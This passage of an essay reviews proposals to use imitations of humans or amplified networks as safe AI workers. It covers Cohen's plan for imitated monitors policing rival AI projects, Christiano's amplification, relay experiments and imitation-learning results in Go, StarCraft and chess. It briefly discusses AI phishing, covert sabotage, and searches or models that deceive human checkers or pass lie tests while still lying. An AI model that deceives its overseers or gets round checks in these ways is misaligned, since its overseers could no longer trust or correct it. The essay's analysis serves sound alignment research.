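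If the cautious team used HSIFAUH, finishing first would give it few workers. By Cohen's simple estimate, it could have about f imitations running by the time the reckless team was ready to take over, or ten for a tenfold lead. The frozen version would provide many more, because training a model usually takes far more computing power than running it. By the memo's figures, a team with 1% of the world's AI computing power could run about 20,000 imitations if it used all of that power for them after training. That would be enough for the narrower kind of policing above, but the frozen version would not ask for help as HSIFAUH does.

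Wei Dai also pointed out that the lead might not last. The reckless team could build a profitable AI for jobs that don't require modelling humans, and spend the profits on more chips. Such an AI would need less computing power than an imitation. Cohen conceded this. If the cautious team's computing power doubled every year and its rival's doubled every six months, for example, a tenfold lead would disappear in about three years and four months.

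Even an imitation that arrived in time would be much weaker than a reinforcement learner at many tasks. Wei Dai compared HSIFAUH with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. If both tried to phish someone, AIXI could model the victim directly and test thousands of messages on that model, whereas the imitation would have to use its model of a human trainer's beliefs about the victim. Cohen agreed that AIXI would do better, but he only needed to have imitations that could phish as well as a person before anyone else could build a system like AIXI.

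Wei Dai suggested narrowing this gap by letting the imitations consult more general prediction programs. Cohen was happy to put a second computer in the house, running a predictor trained on other data, so that the household, and therefore the imitation, would learn to use it. *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, which Wei Dai posted later in 2019, argues for such combinations on the grounds that imitations may be faster and cheaper than humans but no smarter, and so will lose to more general AI unless they have help. But an imitation that followed the predictor's advice on everything would get most of its ability, and possibly its dangers, from a system that was not imitating anyone.

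### Finding a secret project and stopping it

A fleet of monitors might discover that a company or a government was secretly training a dangerous system. The leading team would then have to stop the project, and Wei Dai doubted that the team could do so without starting a war it might lose. The team could shut the project down remotely by hacking, but a government that found out who had sabotaged its data centres could treat the sabotage as an attack.

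Cohen replied that a few dozen people could probably work out the details satisfactorily in a year. When Wei Dai pressed him for reasons, he said that the operators would have total surveillance of the imitations, control all the information that reached them, and be able to reward and punish them using almost no resources. He called this "a dictator's dream". These powers might well keep billions of imitations obedient, but they would have no effect on a foreign government that the team might have to fight, so the objection about war remains unanswered.

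The people in charge might also become less trustworthy. The commenter shminux, one of the first to respond to *Just Imitate Humans?*, worried that humans are fairly harmless only while they have little power over others. Wei Dai had a similar worry about the real people at the top, whose values might change if they had to control so many subordinates indefinitely. Cohen thought history showed that such control was a solvable problem, but Wei Dai knew of no very robust solution. He still thought the proposal might be worth including in a portfolio of approaches, since he was sceptical of the others too.

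### Can human-level workers perform a pivotal act?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects plans of this general kind whatever their timetable. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in 2022, he argues that no AI could be so weak that it is safe, yet strong enough to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. He uses burning all of the world's GPUs as a rough example of the power required, though he doesn't recommend doing this and considers it a mild overestimate of what the task takes.

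His reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. To stop other developers, you must overcome people who don't want you to stop them and are about as capable as you are.
2. If human-level thinking were enough for this, people could do it today.
3. They cannot, so the job requires an AI that can work out things people cannot, and such an AI is not safe merely because it is weak.

Cohen's proposal gives a reason to doubt step 2. Nobody could hire 700 million trustworthy monitors today, since that would be about a fifth of the world's workers. But someone with enough chips might be able to run that many imitations, and none of them would need to think of anything a person could not.

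However, a large workforce helps the police much less if the other side has one too. A company that could copy its own engineers could also copy guards for its computers and staff to hide its projects. The two sides would then be about equally capable again, as step 1 supposes. Cohen's reply therefore depends on the leading team having much more computing power than anyone it wants to stop.

MIRI also gives reasons to expect the job to grow. Yudkowsky predicts that within two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. As computers and algorithms improve, developers with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power will join them. The illustrative 200,000 people above might become 20 million. Watching them would take 2 million monitors, which is as many copies as all the AI chips in the memo's forecast could run. If every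 large developer agreed to hold back, that would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

HSIFAUH would also be hard to train for this job. A developer can record households reviewing suspicious logs thousands of times, but nobody can repeatedly rehearse taking control of the world's AI industry. MIRI makes the same point about AI training in general. In an unfamiliar crisis, HSIFAUH would hand the decision to the real household, which would have no more experience of running the world than anyone else.

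Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts is more favourable to human-level workers than Yudkowsky's essay. It includes making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive now. It also includes building a limited AI that could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, or run uploads like the fifty fast researchers, which nobody else would have. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* prefers running uploads to destroying GPUs, and suggests using AGI to create thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers.

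In both cases, however, an AI with abilities beyond those of today's scientists has to make the uploads, so neither is an exception to Yudkowsky's claim. Cohen hoped to get something similar through ordinary machine learning, without such an AI. But if ordinary machine learning were enough, other developers could do the same, and the leader would no longer be the only one with imitated workers.

Arbital's list counts policing, in the form of a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, as only a borderline case. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would matter enormously, but a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not. A surveillance system that worked forever would be like the joker. One that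 lasted five years would mostly slow the dealing, though by much more than 1%.

Sources disagree about whether a long delay counts as a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to using the term for delaying AGI by years or decades, but Arbital's own list includes the hope that an AI preventing hostile superintelligences would do so only temporarily. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects what Cohen's imitations would have to do. To end the danger for good, they would have to keep up with every later improvement in hardware and algorithms, whereas if a decade is enough, they only need to last until somebody solves alignment.

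### Acting alone or with others

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to planning a pivotal act at all. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that an institution does harm just by intending to perform one, and that the usual arguments for such plans are fallacious. If rivals know that a laboratory is training thousands of imitated hackers to shut them down, they have good reason to work faster, hide what they are doing, or prepare their own attack. They might also spend whatever it took to close the lead in computing power that Cohen's argument relied on.

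Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes an "AI immune system" that includes much more secure internet-connected devices and a network of machines that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. One institution would perform a pivotal act by imposing this system on the world, but several countries and companies could reach a similar outcome by building it together, which Critch calls a pivotal process. He accepts that coordinating so many participants would take more effort, but thinks a pivotal process may be more feasible and require less extreme risks.

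Cohen's original question mentioned coordination as well as a singleton, and Critch's criticism applies only to the singleton. Countries that had agreed to limit AI could use imitations as inspectors, much as Shulman imagined joint teams of uploads enforcing a treaty. Developers would have consented to the monitoring, so the risk of war would be lower, and a small number of inspectors might be enough if they could visit data centres openly. But the imitations could not produce such an agreement on their own.

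Cohen recognised in the post that someone would have to convince every serious AGI laboratory to stick to imitating humans. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, have now backed a statement reproduced in Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It warns that society may need the option to buy time by slowing down, but that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Inspectors could ease that pressure, because a developer gives up less by slowing down if it can check that its rivals have slowed down too. Agreeing to slow down is still a much smaller commitment than giving up every system more capable than a human.

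Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also replied to Yudkowsky in 2022, doubts that safety has to come from one decisive act. He thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise use to grow. Cohen's imitations could contribute to all three without taking control of anything. For example, they might test other companies' models for dangerous behaviour, or find weaknesses in computer networks before a hostile AI did.

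The value of this partial protection depends on how long it has to last. Suppose the imitations reduce the annual chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 35% to 60%. Over fifty years, it rises from about 0.5% to only 8%, so the imitations would probably still fail in the end. A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's safety argument similarly argued in 2025 that relying solely on an AI's weakness for safety is unsound in the long run. The imitations could do much more good if someone used the extra years to solve alignment, and they might do some of that research themselves.

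## An organisation built from imitations of one day's work

Cohen wanted imitations to do jobs that one person can do alone, such as checking a log. Solving alignment may take years of connected thought, which an imitation of one day's work does not obviously provide. Christiano's version of amplification would instead combine very many short efforts.

The efforts are short because this gives the network many more examples to learn from. A hundred people who each work 250 days a year provide 25,000 examples of a day's work, but only 100 examples of a year's work.

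### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method for a system that answers questions. With people who work for a day at a time, it would go like this:

1. People spend a day each on a question, and a network X learns to predict their answers.
2. A person gets a harder question. She has a day to answer it and can send smaller questions to copies of X. The person and her copies together make up Amplify(X).
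3. A new network learns to predict the answers of Amplify(X) from the original questions alone.
4. The new network replaces X, and the process returns to step 2.

Suppose that each person consults ten copies. An answer from the first network stands for one day of work. The second network imitates a person with ten such copies, so its answers stand for 11 days, and the third network's for 111. In general,

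days behind the next network = 1 + 10 × days behind the current one

By the seventh network, each answer would represent 1,111,111 days of work, or about 3,000 years. The network would produce this answer without running the organisation again.

Real training would fall short of this because each new network imitates its teacher imperfectly. Suppose working with copies makes answers 10% better by some measure, and training the next network loses 5% of their quality. Each round then improves the answers by 4.5%. If training loses 10%, each round makes the answers 1% worse, so more rounds do not help.

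*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which every network only learns to imitate. In its full proposal, the person and her copies also inspect the network as its target changes. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead use the amplified team's judgments to define a reward, then train a network to maximise it. That might produce a more capable system, but it would bring back the reinforcement learning that imitation avoids.

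### Splitting up a question

Christiano's 2016 post *Capability amplification* gives a simple example of a person using copies of a system to answer a question that no copy could answer alone. The question is whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. One copy can supply the fact that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and another that it dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. The person compares the two numbers and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

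A small question from alignment research might be which of two tests is better at catching a language model that lies. A person could split it up as follows:

- What kinds of lie should a test catch?
- How often does each test miss a lie?
  - Which experiments have measured this, and on which models?
  - How did the experimenters know which answers were lies?
- How often does each test accuse a truthful model?
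- Could a model learn to pass either test and go on lying?

A copy could look for experiments without knowing why anyone wanted them. The last question is much harder to delegate because it requires thinking of a way to cheat, and the best idea may come from noticing a detail in one experiment that matters only because of a detail in another. If different copies read the two experiments, both might leave out the detail that matters.

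The person in charge must also decide how many false accusations to accept for each lie caught. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about comparing two designs for a public transport system. Copies can estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, but combining their answers involves value judgments. The researchers hope the network will learn these judgments from people while it learns to do the work.

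Christiano and colleagues expect copies to be easier to coordinate than human teams. The copies can work one after another, so the task does not have to be suited to parallel work, and they have no rivalries or careers to protect. The approach can also tolerate very inefficient cooperation, because even a small improvement over a single copy gives the next network something better to imitate.

The 2018 experiments tested the training loop on five artificial problems. In one, the network, X, was given a table that sent each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 moves. A fixed program stood in for the person. To find the result of 20 moves, it asked X where the first ten would lead, then where ten more would lead from there. X answered at random at first, then learned short sequences of moves and used them to learn longer ones.

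The loop solved all five problems and was at most modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers. It consulted the fixed program 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The loop used about twice as much computing per question as ordinary training. These results are good evidence that a network can learn to answer questions its teacher never answered unaided. The experimenters acknowledge that they chose problems a simple program could divide perfectly, so the results are not evidence that people can split up research.

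### Workers who know only algebra

Yudkowsky doubted that research would divide like this. The main example in his 2018 post *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies to many of the objections, is a worker who exists for at most one day, starts out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end. Yudkowsky asks how any number of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains a neural network using how the slope of its error changes, without writing out the full table of those changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

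Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no everyday counterpart. A worker might grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, let alone invent it.

The workers could make up for their ignorance by following rules they did not understand, like the parts of a computer. Enough of them could carry out any program, including one for a dangerous AI. The organisation might then understand calculus even though no member did. But members can apply their good intentions only to what they understand, so if none of them knows what the organisation's calculations are for, none can tell whether they serve a good purpose.

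Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could run a dangerous program in this way. He wanted to combine them in ways that made them more capable without running such a program. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether people can decompose intellectual work. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiment.

Christiano had also raised nearly the same problem. In *Capability amplification*, he asked how people who have never encountered calculus, and have one day each, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in a day. They would somehow have to share the understanding among themselves and still write individual sentences that explained it correctly. He called this a hard problem.

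If a worker has eight hours and needs two to catch up, she can spend six on new work, and a thousand workers have 6,000 useful hours between them. If she needs all eight hours to catch up, there are no useful hours, however many workers there are. Adding workers then helps only if somebody finds a way to divide the material so that each of them has less to learn.

The comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* include a long argument about how much time each worker would need. One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years of combined working time, could match one scientist with a week. The person replying thought that workers could share even a theory too large for any one of them, with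 each holding part of its definition. On this view, people could pass around anything they could state formally, and intuition would only get them to the same conclusions faster.

The reply also dealt with flashes of insight, which are hard to assign to anyone as a task. An organisation could collect a huge number of guesses and check each one, so it would only need to recognise a good idea. But a large enough search might also turn up a bad idea that fools the checkers. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about any powerful search for answers that the workers would approve of, because deceiving them might be easier than giving them a good answer.

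Yudkowsky also compared amplification with computer Go. A Go program can improve by searching further ahead, and the rules determine whether it has won. Research has no such rules, so an organisation must rely on its members' judgment of whether its answers are improving. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than a person with unlimited time to think. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

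Amplification would therefore still have a ceiling, but a much higher one than a single imitation. Christiano similarly argued in a 2016 post that if no organisation of one-day workers can do a task, no number of training rounds will produce a network that can. The ceiling depends on the workers' ability as well as their hours. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But as he understood it, the realistic version of the plan would start with workers less able than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

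### Why an exact copy is hard to make

Yudkowsky thought the most interesting part of the proposal was that an exact imitation of a good person would be exactly as trustworthy as the person. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. An honest programmer would not add a hidden function like that, so an exact imitation of her would not add one either.

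But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. To beat Shūsaku, a great Japanese Go master of the nineteenth century, a program can play any moves good enough to win. Imitating him so well that a scholar could not tell the difference requires finding the moves he would have chosen, including his mistakes. Similarly, people are far more intelligent than pocket calculators, but cannot imitate one without pen and paper.

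Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would have to be superintelligent. If so, developers could probably build a dangerous AI some time before they could build the imitator, which was also Wei Dai's main objection to Cohen's plan. The imitator itself would be an extremely powerful system that nobody yet had a reason to trust, so developers would have to solve alignment before the plan could begin.

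This is a strong argument against relying on perfect copies, but a weaker one against useful imitations. A network that writes the programmer's code without her usual spelling mistakes imitates her less accurately but programs just as well. To be as capable as she is, the network only has to match the parts of her behaviour that get the work done.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make many mistakes, and wanted to ensure that the mistakes made the system less competent without making it dangerous. A more capable overseer, produced by amplification, would look inside each new network for signs that it was aiming at something harmful. Researchers would also search for situations in which the network might behave badly. Christiano considered both tasks hard, and said he would be largely convinced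 his plan was doomed if either proved impossible.

Yudkowsky answered that this depends on how the imitation is imperfect. If the imitation were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide anything in the Rubik's Cube program. He would not have that assurance if it could merely pass for a human in conversation, because it could still do anything harmful that a human inspector would miss.

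### What would make the plan worth trying

Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification:

- Developers can build an AI able to learn these imitations, and imitations of whole organisations of them, before some other AI ends the world.
- The imitations remain good despite their imperfections, even after repeated rounds.
- Together they are capable enough for a pivotal act, and the members' good intentions carry over to the whole.
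- Developers either can trust the AI that does the imitating, or can get faithful imitations out of AIs they mostly do not trust, at a reasonable cost in human labour and computing.

Yudkowsky would accept a computing slowdown of about 20 to 1, but not a million to one. The larger number came from an idea he had heard from Christiano: train a million different predictors, compare them and discard any that a test against real people exposed as unfaithful. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. A team that is ten times slower needs ten times its rival's computing power to keep up, which would use up the entire tenfold lead in the earlier example about Cohen's plan.

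Human labour could be as great a constraint. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that it might take 14 million samples to expose the unfaithful predictors, each sample being a day of one person's thought. He thought it would be hard to clear even 100 people as trustworthy enough to take part. Working every day of the year, 100 people would need about 380 years to provide the samples. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. By then, though, he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors for other reasons and preferred to inspect the networks directly.

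How much work amplification requires depends mainly on step 3 of the loop. A laboratory that ran the whole organisation for every question would need 1,111 days of simulated work by the fourth network, far more than a 20 to 1 slowdown allows. To avoid this, the network must learn to reach the same answers with much less work. Christiano and colleagues expect it to do so, and say it may solve problems in a completely different way from the people who divided them up. The network would then be imitating the organisation's answers but not its reasoning, so people could not rely on it to answer as the organisation would on questions unlike those in its training.

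### Trying it with people

In the comments on the 2018 exchange, someone who appears to be Christiano wrote that there was a good chance people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces, and hoped to see good demonstrations within one or two years. A reader who asked about this two years later was told that such demonstrations probably did not exist yet. Progress on easier questions had been reasonable, but much slower than the commenter had hoped.

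Ben Goldhaber ran one of the early tests, a programming relay, from September to November 2018 with help from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up thinking. As he and Owain Evans explain in *Solving math problems by relay*, each player worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

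The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One problem passed through 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on it between them, but a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which the players could not do in ten minutes each.

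One participant said that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that needed no knowledge of the original problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This suggests that the players did better when they managed to divide the work, and that much of the difficulty was in finding a way to divide it.

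Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than normal work. They had no comparison group, and 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five players. A relay also differs from amplification, in which a person can ask her copies several separate questions and combine the answers.

Ought (2020) tested something closer to this, although the participants judged arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

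Each judge saw only one step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller claims were true, and others estimated how likely one smaller claim was, given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in all.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
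|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting the argument into smaller claims seems to have helped a little, but Ought could not show a significant difference between the last two rows. The researchers also chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. With two other settings, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%, not much better than the 51% that rejecting everything would score.

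Many of the mistakes happened because the relevant evidence was spread over the whole review. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. Judges also often failed to notice missing evidence, which is particularly hard to spot for someone who sees only one step.

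Longer arguments give the judges more chances to make a mistake. The arguments in the last row had 4.2 steps on average, and the method accepted 42% of the true ones. If mistakes at different steps were independent, the judges passed a sound step about 81% of the time. At that rate, they would almost never accept a sound argument with 100 steps. To accept half of such arguments, they would have to pass each sound step 99.3% of the time. Ought hoped that longer arguments would have simpler steps and therefore do better, but the experiment was too small to test this.

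The same numbers are more encouraging for an organisation that only has to maintain the current situation. A reviewer that stops 24 out of 25 bad proposals could be a useful guard, even if it also stops more than half of the good ones. Its usefulness for research depends on how rare good ideas are. If one proposal in ten is sound, slightly over half of those that pass review will be sound. If an organisation relies on a huge search instead of insight, and only one guess in a thousand is sound, about 99% of the guesses that pass will be wrong.

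## Game programs trained on human play

Research has no agreed score, which makes it hard to tell how far an imitated researcher falls short of the real one. In chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II, players have ratings based on their wins and losses. A developer can train a program to copy people with known ratings, without rewarding it for winning, and see whether it plays better or worse than they do. The usefulness ceiling implies that it should play about equally well, but some programs have played much worse than the strong players they copied, and some have played better than the weak players they copied.

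### Copies of strong players

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the best-known comparisons between 2016 and 2019. They are still useful because DeepMind measured its programs both before and after reinforcement learning.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers trained a network for AlphaGo on 28.4 million positions from online games by strong players, ranked 6 to 9 dan. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The researchers then had a copy of the network play about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. After a day of this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

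The original was also weaker than the people it had learned from. On the Elo scale, which the researchers used for their ratings, the chance that player A beats player B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A gap of 230 rating points is roughly one dan rank, and the stronger player wins 79% of the time. The imitating network was rated 1,517, compared with 1,298 for a 2-dan program and about 1,900 for two 6-dan programs. This puts the network at roughly 3 or 4 dan, about two ranks or more below the weakest players it learned from.

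This is probably because strong players consider many possible continuations before choosing a move, and the game record shows only the move they chose. The network took about three milliseconds per move and did not look ahead. Adding a search that played out many continuations to the end of the game raised its rating to 2,416, about 500 points above the 6-dan programs. That is roughly 8 dan, within the range of the players whose games it was trained on.

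This version used no reinforcement learning. The network that suggested moves and the faster program that played out the continuations had both learned from human games. Extra computation therefore restored most or all of the strength lost in copying human players, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve imitations by running them for longer. But the search relied on the rules of Go to determine who had won each simulated game.

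DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The human-trained player was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences unknown to human players, so part of its strength came from playing less like a person.

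AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (DeepMind, 2017). The losing program had also used reinforcement learning, so this score is weaker evidence about imitation than the comparison between two networks of the same design, although it is often used to show how little human data is worth.

The gap was even larger in StarCraft II, where players gather resources, build armies and make thousands of decisions in about ten minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained their program, AlphaStar, to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, about the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting imitators had an average rating of 3,699 on the official game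 server, better than 84% of players but only slightly above the minimum for the first set of games. By the researchers' formula for converting ratings into chances of winning, they would beat a 6,200-rated player less than once in 100,000 games, though the formula is probably unreliable for such a wide gap.

After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final versions had ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, which DeepMind (2019) reports was above 99.8% of active players. Human games remained important. In a simplified version of the experiment, the imitator had a rating of 936 on an internal scale. Reinforcement learning that drew on human games throughout reached 1,540, while reinforcement learning without any human data reached 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program exploring by itself is very unlikely to find a strategy that needs thousands of suitable actions in sequence.

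This result bears on Wei Dai's argument with Cohen about whether dangerous AI would come before safe imitation. AlphaStar needed a model of human play before it could surpass people, as Cohen's argument would suggest. But a poor imitation was enough, so DeepMind built a program that could beat almost everyone without ever having an accurate copy of a top player. Wei Dai was worried about this order of events.

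### Copies of weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess model could play better than the people whose games it learned from. They trained separate models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, with no view of the board, no statement of the rules and no reward for winning. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

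| Highest rating in the training games | Best rating of the model |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no improvement on 1500 |

By the Elo formula, the first model's 450-point lead means it should score about 93% against the best player in its training data.

The gains depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest moves. If the model gives a move probability p, then at temperature τ it plays that move with a probability proportional to

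p^(1/τ)

At a temperature (τ) of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to a person playing it. As τ approaches 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. At τ = 0.001, the first two models surpassed the players whose games they were trained on.

### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

Suppose three chess players each choose the wrong move in a different third of all positions, so each is right 67% of the time. In every position, two of the three find the right move, so a model that matches the mix of their moves gives the right move a probability of two-thirds. At temperature 1, the model is right 67% of the time, like each player. At temperature 0.5, it is right 80% of the time, and if it always chooses the most likely move, it is right every time.

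Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the players in the training data face the same positions equally often, the model can outperform the best of them only at a temperature below 1. At temperature 1, its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a vote among the players. How much this helps depends on how their mistakes overlap.

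| Mistakes of the three players | Right at temperature 1 | Right when always choosing the likeliest move |
|---|---|---|
| Each errs in a different third of positions | 67% | 100% |
| Each errs in a random third, always choosing the same wrong move as the others who err | 67% | 74% |
| All err in the same third, in the same way | 67% | 67% |

The chess results fit this explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The improvement was much larger in a few positions than in the rest. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different positions, the vote removes most of them.

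Imitating just one person can work the same way if her mistakes are random. The programmer in the keystroke example misspells a variable name one time in fifty. At temperature 1 her imitation does the same, but at a low temperature it would type the correct spelling every time. This could matter a great deal in long tasks, because if she gets each step right 99% of the time, she completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. An imitation that removed all her random mistakes would always succeed.

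Premise 1 of the usefulness ceiling is therefore too pessimistic about work in which people know what to do but occasionally make mistakes. If a person makes the same mistake every time, the imitation learns it as the most likely action, so the premise isn't too pessimistic about those mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because its training games were less varied. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they found less variety of moves in the training sets that included stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If the stronger player understands something the weaker one does not, averaging many weaker players won't supply it.

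This is plausible, but three training sets are not much evidence, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models also ended up near 1500, which is suspicious because a network of that size, playing without a board, might have been unable to do much better whatever games it learned from.

### Beyond chess

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows lowering the temperature can help outside chess, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

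A 2025 follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made that comparison possible by using simulated experts. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could have learned them beforehand. They then generated text from simulated experts with different knowledge and trained small language models on it.

In one experiment, each of 100 experts had the right answer to only 20% of the questions and a random wrong answer to the rest. A model trained on their text answered more than 80% correctly at a low temperature, but only about 20% at temperature 1. At a low temperature, the right answer only has to be the most common one, even if most experts are wrong. On a typical question, about 20 experts know the right answer. If the other 80 choose at random among 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets fewer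 than two votes on average.

Real people often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than any of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each of them writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text is right with probability

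0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

This works even at temperature 1, because the better expert provides most of the examples on each subject. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects. An imitator can therefore know far more than any single demonstrator, as today's chatbots do.

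Combining what different people know was harder. For example, one expert might know which town a woman comes from, and another might know who founded the town, but neither knows who founded her home town. The researchers trained a model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert would know. The model learned nearly all of the separate facts but answered only 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised this to 37%.

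Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, before it answered. This gives some support to amplification, which also breaks a question into steps that someone already knows how to do. But these questions were very easy to break up, because each one specified which two facts to look for. A researcher usually has to find out which facts belong together, and the experiment did not test that. Abreu and colleagues also leave aside what they call "skill discovery".

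### A move that one player in a thousand sees

Lowering the temperature removes unusual moves whether they are good or bad. Suppose that in some position 999 players out of 1,000 choose a safe move, and one sees a sacrifice that wins the game. At temperature 1, a model that copies them plays the sacrifice once in a thousand attempts. At 0.5 it plays it about once in a million, and near zero effectively never. A blunder that one player in a thousand makes would disappear at the same rate. The probabilities reflect only how common a move is, so they can't be used to distinguish moves that are rare because they are foolish from moves that are rare because they are hard to find.

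Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce new solutions that human experts could not devise. The same applies to solutions that only a few experts could devise, unless the developer can get the model to imitate those experts in particular.

A shared mistake causes a similar problem. If four in five researchers accept a false assumption, an imitation at temperature 1 rejects it about one time in five, but at a low temperature it would accept the assumption every time. This is a serious risk in a young field such as alignment, where nobody can be sure the majority is right, and the imitation's consistency might make the mistake look better supported than it is.

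A laboratory could keep the temperature at 1 and let the imitation try many times. In 1,000 attempts, it would have a 63% chance of playing the winning sacrifice at least once. Someone or something would then have to recognise that this attempt was better than the others.

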